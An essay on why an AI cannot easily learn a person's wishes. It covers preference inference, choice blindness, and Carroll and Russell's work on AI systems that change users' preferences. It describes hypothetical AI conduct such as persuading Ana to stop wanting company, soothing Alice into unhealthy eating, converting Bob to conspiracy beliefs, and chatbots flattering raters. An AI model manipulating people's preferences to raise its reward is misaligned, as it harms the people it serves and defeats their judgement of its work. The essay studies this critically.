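A rule for combining the parts can be fair in one respect and harsh in another. Kulveit and Hadshar discuss a theorem by the researcher Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several players with different beliefs. If the machine's policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for another, then over time it must favour whichever player's beliefs best predict what the machine observes. Suppose the players are two parts of Ana, one that wants parties and expects them to go well, and one that wants quiet and expects parties to go badly. If the second part forecasts better, the AI gradually comes to serve that part, although being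 bad at forecasting parties is no reason for the first part to count for less. Kulveit and Hadshar call the theorem a partial solution and "somewhat cruel".

Ana's meta-preferences might decide the matter. If she wishes that she needed people less, the AI could side with the part of her that wants quiet. But her meta-preferences may be as divided as her preferences. She may wish she needed people less on the evening a friend cancels, and hate the thought the next day when her sister rings. She could settle into needing little company or a lot, and approve of herself either way. Kulveit and Hadshar suspect, from intuition rather than measurement, that people have many such stable states, possibly infinitely many. If so, the AI would face the same conflict among her meta-preferences. Some meta-preferences do settle such conflicts, as when a smoker quits and never regrets it.

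### What behaviour leaves open

The AI could instead watch Ana and work out what she wants from what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observation alone can never settle it, however long it lasts. They assume that the AI already knows the person's entire policy π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation. They then divide the policy into a reward function R, which says how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair explains the person if

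p(R) = π

Every reward function belongs to some pair that passes this test, because there is a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. Even complete knowledge of Ana's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. In any reasonable programming language, three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be.

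| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ana's two refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the most rewarding action | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She wanted to refuse, as she has wanted everything she ever did |
| Always takes the least rewarding action | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She hated refusing, as she has hated everything she ever did |
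| Ignores rewards and follows her policy | 0 for everything | She wanted nothing either way |

They are short because a few instructions are enough to build each of them from π, and no explanation can be much shorter than π itself. A sensible account would say that Ana likes company, is nervous in groups and underrates how much she will enjoy herself. It must also specify how strong each bias is, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but do not prove it.

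Even if the AI found the sensible account, it would also have to consider the opposite account. For any planner p there is a planner −p, which treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. The pair (−p, −R) therefore predicts exactly the same behaviour as (p, R), and the two minus signs add almost nothing to its length. As a result, the AI cannot use simplicity to decide whether to give Ana what she wants or the exact opposite.

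Their example is a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has the last two tens, which is unlikely, though he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his manner, that he has the tens. These goals are opposites, but both lead a rational Alice to call. Seeing her play a hand when she knew Bob's cards would help an observer work out which goal she had, but only if the observer already assumed a good deal about how people pursue what they want.

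Readers of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* thought that obvious assumptions would be enough to infer a person's values from their behaviour. One of them had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which counts against the idea that people do whatever they like least. Armstrong agreed that any one absurd interpretation is easy to exclude, but thought so many others remain that someone who kept excluding them would end up writing out the person's values by hand. The reader was not persuaded that it would take so much, and neither of them had a worked-out list of assumptions to test.

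The theorem concerns what an observer can infer, so Ana could still have perfectly definite preferences. People also infer one another's wishes fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. They are probably good enough for dinner invitations, but nobody has had reason to form any about the extreme plans that a search through a billion plans could find.

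### Asking the person

The AI could also get around the theorem by asking Ana for her ranking, if she has a definite one and can report it. Psychologists have found that people often form their answers only when asked, and that irrelevant details affect those answers.

In the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the riskier one. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain this preference reversal away, but it persisted in their experiments, including one with real money. An AI that learned from choices and an AI that learned from prices would rank the same two bets in opposite orders. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social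 security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods.

Choice blindness experiments test whether people notice when they are given something other than what they chose. In the first, published in 2005, participants picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. On some trials, the experimenter switched the photographs by sleight of hand before the explanation. Participants pointed out only 13% of the switches, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). When they did not point out a switch, they generally gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down.

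Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people notice when their stated moral opinions are reversed. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). When a participant turned back to the first page, a slip of paper holding some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, leaving the ratings beside statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that they should be allowed to. Participants read out and discussed three answers, two of them reversed. They missed more than half of the reversals, and 69% of them missed at least one. Many argued fluently for the view they had just rejected. People with stronger opinions on a statement noticed more often, but they still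 missed 31% of the reversals when they had answered 1 or 9.

Results for political opinions were less consistent. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered survey answers during a Swedish election campaign so that voters seemed to belong to the opposing camp. The voters detected at most 22% of the changes, and some shifted their voting intentions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no such shift in Argentina. Their participants were also less confident about the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the change, as if some trace of the original opinion remained.

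Preferences that do change may soon change back. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the face experiment on computers with 32 people in Singapore, who pointed out 17% of the switches at the time. Later that day, the participants rated every face. On a standardised scale, they rated the face they had originally chosen 0.91 higher than the alternative if they had explained their real choice, but only 0.38 higher if they had explained a switched one. About two weeks later, the differences were 0.58 and 0.55, and the effect had disappeared.

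Grassi and colleagues question whether people are blind to their choices at all. They ran two computer experiments with 64 participants in total and measured pupil size, because pupils widen with surprise. Participants' pupils widened after the experimenters switched a picture, even when the participants made no comment. Afterwards the experimenters revealed that they had switched some pictures and asked which ones. Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants had noticed 65.5% of the switches they didn't comment on. Some had assumed that they pressed the wrong key, and others thought the switches were part of the experiment.

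That estimate combines two different results. With colour photographs, participants later identified 83% of the switches they had not mentioned. With black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original experiment, they identified 29%. By then they also knew that there had been switches, so they may have reconstructed some of what they remembered. Still, the study makes it hard to maintain that people have no access to their own choices. Learning preferences from what people say remains a problem, though, because a participant who notices the switch but politely explains the wrong picture leaves the same misleading record as one who notices nothing.

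Choosing something may itself create a preference for it. In the classic experiment, people rate some objects, choose between two of them, then rate them all again, and the chosen object's rating usually rises. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (2013) explains that part of this rise can be an artefact. The first rating is only a rough measure, and the choice gives more evidence of what the person already liked, so the second rating tends to agree with the choice even if the person's preferences haven't changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by having people choose blindly. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment in which blind choices still raised people's ratings, provided they believed the choice was their own. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* (2017) found no effect of blind choice in 44 people, and explains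 this by saying that the effect is small.

People seem to improvise most when the options are similar, unfamiliar or unimportant to them. Grassi and colleagues mention a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the switches. Ana would surely notice if the AI mistook her sister for a stranger. But a powerful search turns up unfamiliar options, and if the AI asked her to compare two of them, she might well make up her answer on the spot.

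### Several models of one person

Charlie Steiner, who writes on how AI systems could learn human values, accepts most of this but thinks the problem is still manageable. The usual version of Goodhart's law compares the AI's target with what the person truly values. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner objects that people are physical systems with no list of values inside them. To say what Ana wants, somebody has to choose a way of modelling her, and several ways may fit the facts equally well. Ana has no hidden set of true values for the AI to be uncertain about.

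Steiner therefore restates the law as a conflict between models. If an AI optimises hard for the preferences that one reasonable model attributes to Ana, it tends to produce states of the world that are bad for her according to other reasonable models. The AI can then fail even if no model of her preferences is the true one. It might model her in a way she would object to, or settle disagreements between the models in a way she would dislike. It might also change the world so much that describing her as having preferences no longer makes sense. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for this kind of breakdown, in which the concepts on which someone built a goal stop working. Ana's wish relies on the concept of a visitor, for example, and it is unclear whether a companion that the AI manufactured for the purpose would be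 one.

On this account, the AI does not have to find a single best outcome. It only has to choose one from the range where the reasonable models of the person's preferences agree. Steiner doubts that the AI would miss much by avoiding outcomes outside that range, because he thinks preferences break down there and does not expect those outcomes to include some indescribable heaven.

A commenter replied that the future always differs from the past, especially once AIs start inventing things, so sometimes every available option will be unfamiliar. The proposal is also circular, because the AI needs a model of Ana to learn her meta-preferences, but those meta-preferences determine which models are reasonable and how to settle disagreements between them. Steiner acknowledges this and considers it acceptable. Kulveit and Hadshar's worry about conflicts that only move up a level applies here too,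 and Steiner lists how to draw out such higher-order preferences among the unsolved problems.

Armstrong has much the same doubts but still wants to construct a utility function. Steiner's *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes his plan. The AI would collect partial preferences, which are simple judgements that one thing is better than another in a particular context. It would sort them by level, with preferences about preferences at the top, and combine them from the top down. The resulting function would rank everything, including worlds Ana could never have imagined, and much of that ranking would come from the procedure.

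### Ana's wish beyond familiar ground

Suppose the AI has three reasonable readings of "not lonely". Ana might want company, to stop feeling the pain of missing people, or to be needed by others. The AI scores six plans on each reading, using numbers invented for this example.

| Plan | Company | No ache | Being needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weekly call with her sister | 4 | 4 | 4 |
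| The call and a choir | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Companions around her day and night | 100 | 5 | 3 |
| A drug that removes the ache | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A town that cannot function without her | 40 | 3 | 100 |

The first three plans rank in the same order however the AI weights the readings, so what Ana has done or said about ordinary evenings need not reveal the weights. The ranking of the extreme plans depends entirely on them. With equal weights, the AI builds the town. If being needed counts half as much, it surrounds her with companions, and if the ache counts double, it gives her the drug. No fact about Ana makes one set of weights correct, but the AI must use some set, and its choice determines how she spends the rest of her life.

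A commenter on Alexander's essay proposed a more cautious rule, under which the AI would scale the readings so that they roughly agree on ordinary cases, and then choose the plan whose worst score is highest. That plan is the call and the choir, with a worst score of 5. Using this rule means giving up the very high scores, and someone still has to decide which readings to include. Adding a fourth reading on which Ana dislikes singing would be enough to rule out the choir.

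The AI could ask her whether she would rather have company at every hour or a town that depends on her. She would probably give an answer but, judging by the moral survey, she might defend the opposite answer a few minutes later if the AI read it back to her as her own.

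## The view that the AI would change the person's preferences

If Ana's answers depend partly on how and when someone asks, an AI that can rearrange her street can probably change her preferences too. Russell has long argued that an AI scored on how well it satisfies a person's future preferences would have a reason to do this, because changing the person is sometimes easier than changing the world to suit them. The outcome could then be bad even if the AI understood Ana perfectly and she had a complete ranking of every possible world, because the AI could alter the ranking.

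### The user as part of the environment

Russell's usual example is the social media feed. The designers want people to click, and they expect the algorithm to learn what people like. In his lecture slides, Russell adds that the algorithm can also get clicks by making people more predictable, since it is easier to find posts for someone whose reactions are predictable. According to Computing's *Social media*, he said in his BBC Reith Lectures that such an algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", where "environment" meant the user's mind.

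The algorithm can change a reader's preferences without malice or any concept of a mind. It tries out sequences of posts and repeats those that bring in more clicks, whether they work by changing the reader or by pleasing them. Russell holds more generally that a highly competent machine with an imperfectly specified objective would be enough to cause a catastrophe, even without consciousness or goals of its own.

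It is harder to show that real feeds have changed people in this way. Extreme posts get clicks immediately, so an algorithm with no incentive to change anyone might still show many of them. Better evidence would be an algorithm that accepts fewer clicks today in order to change a user so that they click more next month. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll, Russell and three colleagues leave open whether recommendation systems in use have learned harmful long-term strategies of this kind. The paper notes that most of these systems optimise only for immediate engagement.

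The paper opens with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that people are more satisfied when it soothes their worries about their health than when it constantly encourages them to eat well. It therefore soothes Alice, who ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

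### A reward function that can change

Engineers usually model an AI's choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the AI takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the transition. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over a number of steps called the horizon.

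Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change along the way. They write θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person would judge an event. The AI's action now influences both the next state of the world and the next state of the person, with probability

T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

A person can score the same event differently after their preferences change. If no policy is best under every set of preferences θ the person could come to have, somebody has to decide which set should be used to score the outcomes.

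In the paper's main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can show him some, which makes him a believer at the next step, or do nothing, in which case he keeps or returns to his natural views.

| Bob's current state | Score if the AI shows him conspiracy theories | Score if the AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, much as a recommendation system adds up clicks. When it first shows him conspiracy theories, he gives a score of −100, because he still has his natural preferences. But they also make him a believer, so he scores the second batch at 100, which brings the total to zero. From the third step onwards the total is positive.

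| Steps in the plan | Total if the AI always shows conspiracy theories | Total if it always does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Someone could defend the AI by saying that the sum already counts the natural Bob's dislike, and that if the influenced Bob enjoys himself so much more, perhaps he is better off. On this view, if the natural Bob minds more than −100 suggests, he should have given a lower score. Carroll and colleagues reply that adjusting scores in this way starts a bidding war. The natural Bob could lower his score until influencing him no longer raised the total, the influenced Bob could raise his until it did again, and neither would have a reason to stop. The sum also assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth the same as 100 from the other, which is difficult to check.

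A less familiar example in the paper's appendix is a stronger objection to the defence. A person in their original state gives the AI a score of 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influencing them. In their changed state, they give it 25 for doing nothing and 20 for influencing them. In both states, they would rather the AI left them alone. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI therefore influences them anyway, only because the changed person gives higher scores for everything. It could do the same to Ana by making her a more generous rater.

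### Why the original preferences are no safe anchor

An obvious remedy is to record the person's preferences at the start and score every outcome by them. The AI then gains nothing by influencing the person to be enthusiastic about something else, and if the person starts with their natural views, it doesn't change them.

But if the designers record Bob's preferences when he already believes conspiracy theories, the AI's best policy is to keep showing them to him for ever. If he stopped believing them by chance, the AI would convert him again, since that fits his recorded preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every year may not help, because if the AI has kept him a believer, he will say he wants more conspiracy theories.

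The paper also gives an example of lock-in from a cooking game where people come to like whatever job they do. A player starts out caring only about carrying plates of soup. On the way back from a corner of the kitchen, the player could easily drop an onion in a pot, which would help the team. A robot that served the player's initial preferences would block the way, because one onion would begin to give the player a taste for onions. A robot that served the player's preferences at each moment would instead block the plates until the player gave up and learned to like onions, because every soup takes three onions and someone who likes them has more chances to enjoy the game.

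An AI that keeps judging a person's life by their initial preferences can also push the person away from those preferences. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it until his AI assistant motivates him. He then becomes a poet and hates it. An AI that scores his life by his original ambition keeps encouraging him, although he no longer has that ambition and would now give each step −10.

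Derek's case is less clear-cut than Bob's. He accepted beforehand that poetry might make him unhappy, and a friend who got him through a bad first year would be helping him. But under this objective, nothing Derek feels later can count, whether he has been a poet for one year or thirty.

Carroll and colleagues give another example, which they admit is rather implausible. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI makes him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but is miserable about falling short of three.

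### Long plans and short ones

To say that an AI influenced someone, there has to be some account of how the person would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare the AI's policy with an inaction policy, under which it does nothing at every step. An objective creates an influence incentive if, for every best policy π*,

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

In words, the AI cannot do as well as possible on that objective without changing how the person's preferences are likely to develop. This definition does not depend on the AI's intentions, so it includes side effects. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible side effect in medicine. Junior radiologists learn to read scans from an AI's annotations and come to look for the same patterns it detects. They confirm its suggestions, and the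 AI learns from their confirmations. The doctors' judgement no longer provides an independent check on the AI, even though nobody set out to change it.

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, influencing a person is optimal if the AI's planning horizon is long enough. Their theorem covers a person with two possible cognitive states, who cannot return to the first after moving to the second, in a finite world where the result of every action is certain. Suppose the AI maximises the total of the scores the person gives at each step, and can get a higher average score after the person moves to the second state than it ever could before. Then, over a long enough horizon, every optimal policy changes the person, because the AI loses points on the change only once but gains at every step afterwards. If the change loses 1,000 points and then brings in an extra half point per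 step, the AI breaks even after 2,000 steps.

The margin can be tiny, but the theorem does not show that a more rewarding state exists for any real person, and few changes in people are strictly irreversible. The theorem does not cover Bob, for instance, because he recovers whenever the AI does nothing. Yet his case shows that influencing a person can increase the AI's reward even when the theorem's conditions are not met.

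Shortening the AI's planning horizon would prevent some kinds of influence but encourage others. An AI that looked only one step ahead would leave Bob alone because it would count only the immediate loss of 100. It also could not carry out any scheme that took longer than one step. But it would choose a misleading clickbait headline that gets a click today, because the reader's disillusionment with the whole service tomorrow would come too late to count. An AI that looks further ahead does better with ordinary news. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons, but a longer horizon might allow a recommendation system to discover how to make its users addicted.

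There may be no safe planning length in between. In one of the paper's constructed examples, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one point less in each step after that. Influence is the best policy only for plans of 6 to 15 steps, so an engineer who tested the system at 5 and 20 steps would find nothing wrong.

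It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. In 2016, YouTube appeared to make one choice at a time, picking each recommendation by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. But if engineers keep retraining such a predictor on the results of its own recommendations, then under favourable conditions those recommendations approach the ones a long-term planner would make.

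### Eight ways to score a changing person

No horizon is safe in general, so Carroll and colleagues ask whether a better objective could solve the problem. They compare eight objectives, which differ in whose scores the AI counts. The table assumes that Bob starts with his natural views and that plans last at least three steps, except under the myopic objective.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What the AI does with Bob | What the AI does with Derek | What it permits or forbids |
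|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Permits any change that pays off in later scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step | Permits any means of winning the final verdict |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet for good | Permits lock-in; forbids serving a change of mind |
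| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet for good | Permits serving natural changes of mind; ignores improvements that only the AI could bring about |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI does not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Forbids all influence, including good influence |
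| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Forbids slow schemes; permits quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Permits whatever that version approves of |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Forbids anything that some version would find worse than inaction |

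Final reward gives the AI the most freedom to manipulate, because only the person's final judgement of the plan counts and the AI has the whole plan to influence it. In Derek's case, the AI stops encouraging him just before the end. His old ambition returns, and he then approves of years that he hated at the time. Carroll and colleagues think this objective is close to the usual training of chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. A chatbot can then gain by flattering its readers or hiding information from them, and researchers have run experiments to see how far this happens.

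The natural shifts objective resembles an earlier proposal from some of the same researchers. According to CITRIS, a University of California research institute, they suggested that companies choose recommendation algorithms that stay closer to how a user's preferences would evolve naturally. This avoids fixing anyone's preferences at their starting point. But people also develop bad habits on their own, and without the AI's influence, Derek never loses the ambition that makes him miserable.

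An AI that served Ana's idealised preferences would be optimising privileged reward, if somebody could find out what those preferences were. But serving one version of a person does not prevent the person from changing. Pursuing Derek's ambition, for example, destroys it.

ParetoUD is the paper's most cautious proposal that still allows some influence. The letters UD stand for "unambiguous desirability". A policy π has this property if

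EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach

where EU_θ is the expected total according to that version of the person. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks a Pareto optimal one, with the person's versions taking the place of the players in Critch's theorem. Taylor, for example, cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is best, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career.

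Bob's natural version rejects every policy that includes conspiracy theories, so the rule only allows the AI to leave him alone. Any one version can block a plan, however much the others would gain. This makes the rule safe, but it also means the rule often recommends inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good actions, its designers should reconsider whether to build it.

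The problem probably gets worse as the AI gets stronger. Every version of Ana that any policy could produce has a veto, even if the AI would never choose that policy. A weak assistant can turn Ana into only a few different people, but a superintelligence could turn her into a hermit, a fanatic or someone who hates music, and each of those versions could veto her joining a choir.

Inaction can also be hard to identify. A news feed has to show something, so the paper's clickbait example counts showing ordinary news as inaction. The paper describes this choice as somewhat arbitrary. Overall, it finds that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful.

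### Value capture

A person's values may also change without any plan to change them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it "value capture" when people adopt a simplified measure of something they value as their own value. Someone who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up caring about the steps themselves. They might stay up late walking to reach 10,000 when sleep would do them more good.

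Any AI that pursues Ana's wish has to put a number on it. If it asks her every evening to rate how lonely she feels, she may begin to think of a good evening as one with a good score. This could happen even if the AI gains nothing from it, because she sees the number every day and it is much clearer than what she meant by "lonely".

Ordinary conversation could have a similar effect. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies, so repeated choices are weak evidence of a fixed preference. This feedback loop does not always escalate, and other experiences can interrupt it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a more sinister version, preference laundering, in which a system gradually moves users towards commercially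 or politically valuable wishes and then appears merely to serve them. Preference laundering requires an outside interest, which the thought experiment excludes, whereas value capture requires only a measure and a person who keeps looking at it.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees with Nguyen that something goes wrong in such cases but thinks it is not obvious what. A simplified measure by definition omits part of what people value, but it also lets them make decisions when the full value is too complicated to measure, so the omission alone does not show that they are worse off. Neth therefore looks for the conditions under which maximising a proxy does harm. One is that the world already contains a reasonable amount of something the proxy omits, and that losing it would leave people worse off than they are now, however high the proxy rose.

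Neth gives the example of a university department that measures its research success by counting publications. At first the count encourages useful work. Eventually the staff flood the journals with variations of the same paper, and no number of extra papers makes up for the lost significance. The department would have benefited from counting publications if it had stopped at the right moment.

The reply is fair, so Nguyen's side has to show harm in each case. But value capture also weakens one remedy Neth considers, which is to maximise the proxy until things seem to be getting worse and then stop. This works only if people can still sense the decline. Staff who have come to care about the publication count for its own sake would see no reason to stop while it was rising.

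### When changing someone is legitimate

Not every change that an AI might cause is objectionable. Teachers and therapists change people as part of their work, and Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. A therapy chatbot that served only its user's initial preferences might encourage the user's existing unhealthy patterns of thought.

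Telling good influence from bad is difficult even in simple cases. In an example from the paper's appendix, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone 10. When energised, she rates being nudged 100 and being left alone −100. Bob's ratings are the same, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. Any objective that uses only the ratings must treat the two cases alike, so those people would think it gets at least one of them wrong.

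The designers could add information missing from the numbers, such as the facts that exercise is healthy and the conspiracy theories are false. That would distinguish the two cases, but only because somebody had decided which facts should matter. An AI that dealt with someone's whole life would face many such cases, most of them less obvious than these.

Philosophers have proposed tests that rely on the person's own judgement. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person afterwards judges that they are better off. Richard Pettigrew objects that a manipulated person may approve only because of the manipulation, and suggests that the person should agree both before and after. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to long sequences of actions and to every version the person could become. Neither Pettigrew's test nor Paul and Sunstein's separates Diana from Bob, because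 both people approve of the AI's influence afterwards but not beforehand. Paul and Sunstein's test therefore allows the influence in both cases, while Pettigrew's forbids it.

Pettigrew's objection seems especially strong for a superintelligence. When a friend persuades Ana to try a choir and she is glad of it later, her gladness is evidence that it was a good idea, since she could easily have hated it. But if an AI can make her glad of whatever it does, her gladness is very weak evidence that it did the right thing.

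Requiring approval beforehand can be too strict, though. *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?* reports Russell's question of whether it could ever make sense for someone who prefers A to choose to prefer B. It could for a smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes, or a patient who asks a therapist to cure a fear of crowds, because their meta-preferences permit the change in advance. Carroll and colleagues admit that their model cannot represent such preferences directly, since its reward functions score events but not the change from one reward function to another.

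Education is a harder case, because a child who finds music boring cannot yet judge what it would be like to love it. Parents insist on lessons anyway, and sometimes their children thank them. People tolerate this partly because a music teacher has limited power and the child can give up. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would similarly limit how far and how fast an AI may shift someone's preferences. How the AI shifts them also matters. Showing Diana her own record of how she felt after exercise gives her a reason she can check, but frightening her with an invented heart condition does not, even if she ends up running just as far.

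### Ana in December

Suppose, as before, that the AI maximises the score Ana gives each evening for the rest of her life. It compares two plans. Under the first, she has a choir and regular calls to her sister, and her scores average 7 out of 10 because friends cancel and some evenings are dull. Under the second, the AI spends a month persuading her that other people are tiring and that she was never really sociable. Her scores average 4 during that month and 9 from then on, because she no longer wants company and so doesn't miss it.

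Persuasion scores 3 points lower than the other plan on each of the first 30 evenings, then 2 points higher every evening after that. It catches up after 75 evenings and is more than 21,000 points ahead after 30 years. By December Ana lives alone, sees nobody and is content. If her sister asked whether the AI had done what Ana wanted, Ana would sincerely say yes.

A superintelligence might not need to change Ana's preferences. If it could find her company so good that she gave every evening a 10, it would gain nothing by changing them, and the condition in Carroll and colleagues' theorem would not hold. More power makes her existing preferences easier to satisfy but also easier to change, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. If the scale had no upper limit, however, changing her preferences could always add a few more points.

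Optimising for the preferences Ana had in January would prevent the month of persuasion but cause other problems. In January, Ana likes having her mornings to herself. If she fell in love in June and wanted company at breakfast, the AI would still keep her mornings free of company, and it might have scored higher by preventing the couple from meeting. She might also turn out like Derek. If she had asked for a house full of people and then couldn't bear it, the AI would keep filling the house.

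Under ParetoUD, the AI would have to find a plan that no possible version of Ana would consider worse than inaction. One possible Ana is a contented hermit the AI could have turned her into, who would object to the choir and might also object to the weekly calls. The AI would then do nothing, and Ana would stay as lonely as she was when she asked for help.

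## The view that a capable AI would do what was meant

Optimists about the thought experiment expect a capable AI to understand Ana's wish as a friend would. A friend could suggest a choir without first consulting every person Ana might become, and would know that she didn't want anyone to get her sister dismissed, though Ana never mentioned it. The optimists think the literal genie is a poor model of any system that understands people well, and they point to language models as evidence. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump had to work from a photograph and a distance because it couldn't read English. A chatbot can, and anyone who asks one how to get their mother out of a burning building will get the advice to call the fire brigade.

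### How developers tell models to read a request

Developers ask their models to interpret requests this way. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude to start with what the person immediately wants, interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, but someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its argument rewritten.

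Claude should also consider the aim behind the request. A programmer who asks it to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. It should also follow standards that people would seldom think to mention, such as keeping to the programming language they are already using. Under the constitution, Claude should respect people's right to make their own decisions and give weight to their long-term wellbeing, without being paternalistic. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for its own models, those models should similarly act on what a user implies without overstepping.

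These rules cover much of what the genie stories leave out. They also require judgement at every step, because they don't specify how much weight to give a person's long-term interest against what the person has just asked for.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made the fullest case for the optimists in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He separates two problems a developer would have to solve. The first, which MIRI called value identification, is to find a function that gives the value of any outcome accurately enough for a machine to optimise it safely. The second is to get an AI to pursue that function.

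Barnett argues that MIRI used to consider both problems hard. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he said the flooded workshop in *Fantasia*, Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, was pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that the goal Mickey Mouse gave the broom left out other things Mickey cared about.

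GPT-4 then turned out to give reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people intended, even when their instructions were imprecise. Barnett concluded that GPT-4 was probably on the way to an adequate solution to value identification, meaning one about as good as people are at it. On this view, developers would soon be able to describe an outcome to a model, ask whether it was good or bad, and use the answers as the function.

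Yudkowsky rejected a different claim in his 2024 note. Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to have trouble understanding human values. He guesses that MIRI expected machines to master language only just before they became dangerous, too late for that mastery to help anyone specify a goal. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

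A year later, Barnett restated his point more simply, saying that language models are fairly general AIs, yet they usually act on what the user meant, without the rigid literalness that many people writing about AI safety around 2015 had expected.

### Knowing and caring

The standard reply to the optimists is that an AI can understand a wish perfectly without being moved to fulfil it or, in the words of the title of Bensinger's essay, "The genie knows but doesn't care". MIRI's technical agenda gives a human parallel. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they still use contraceptives.

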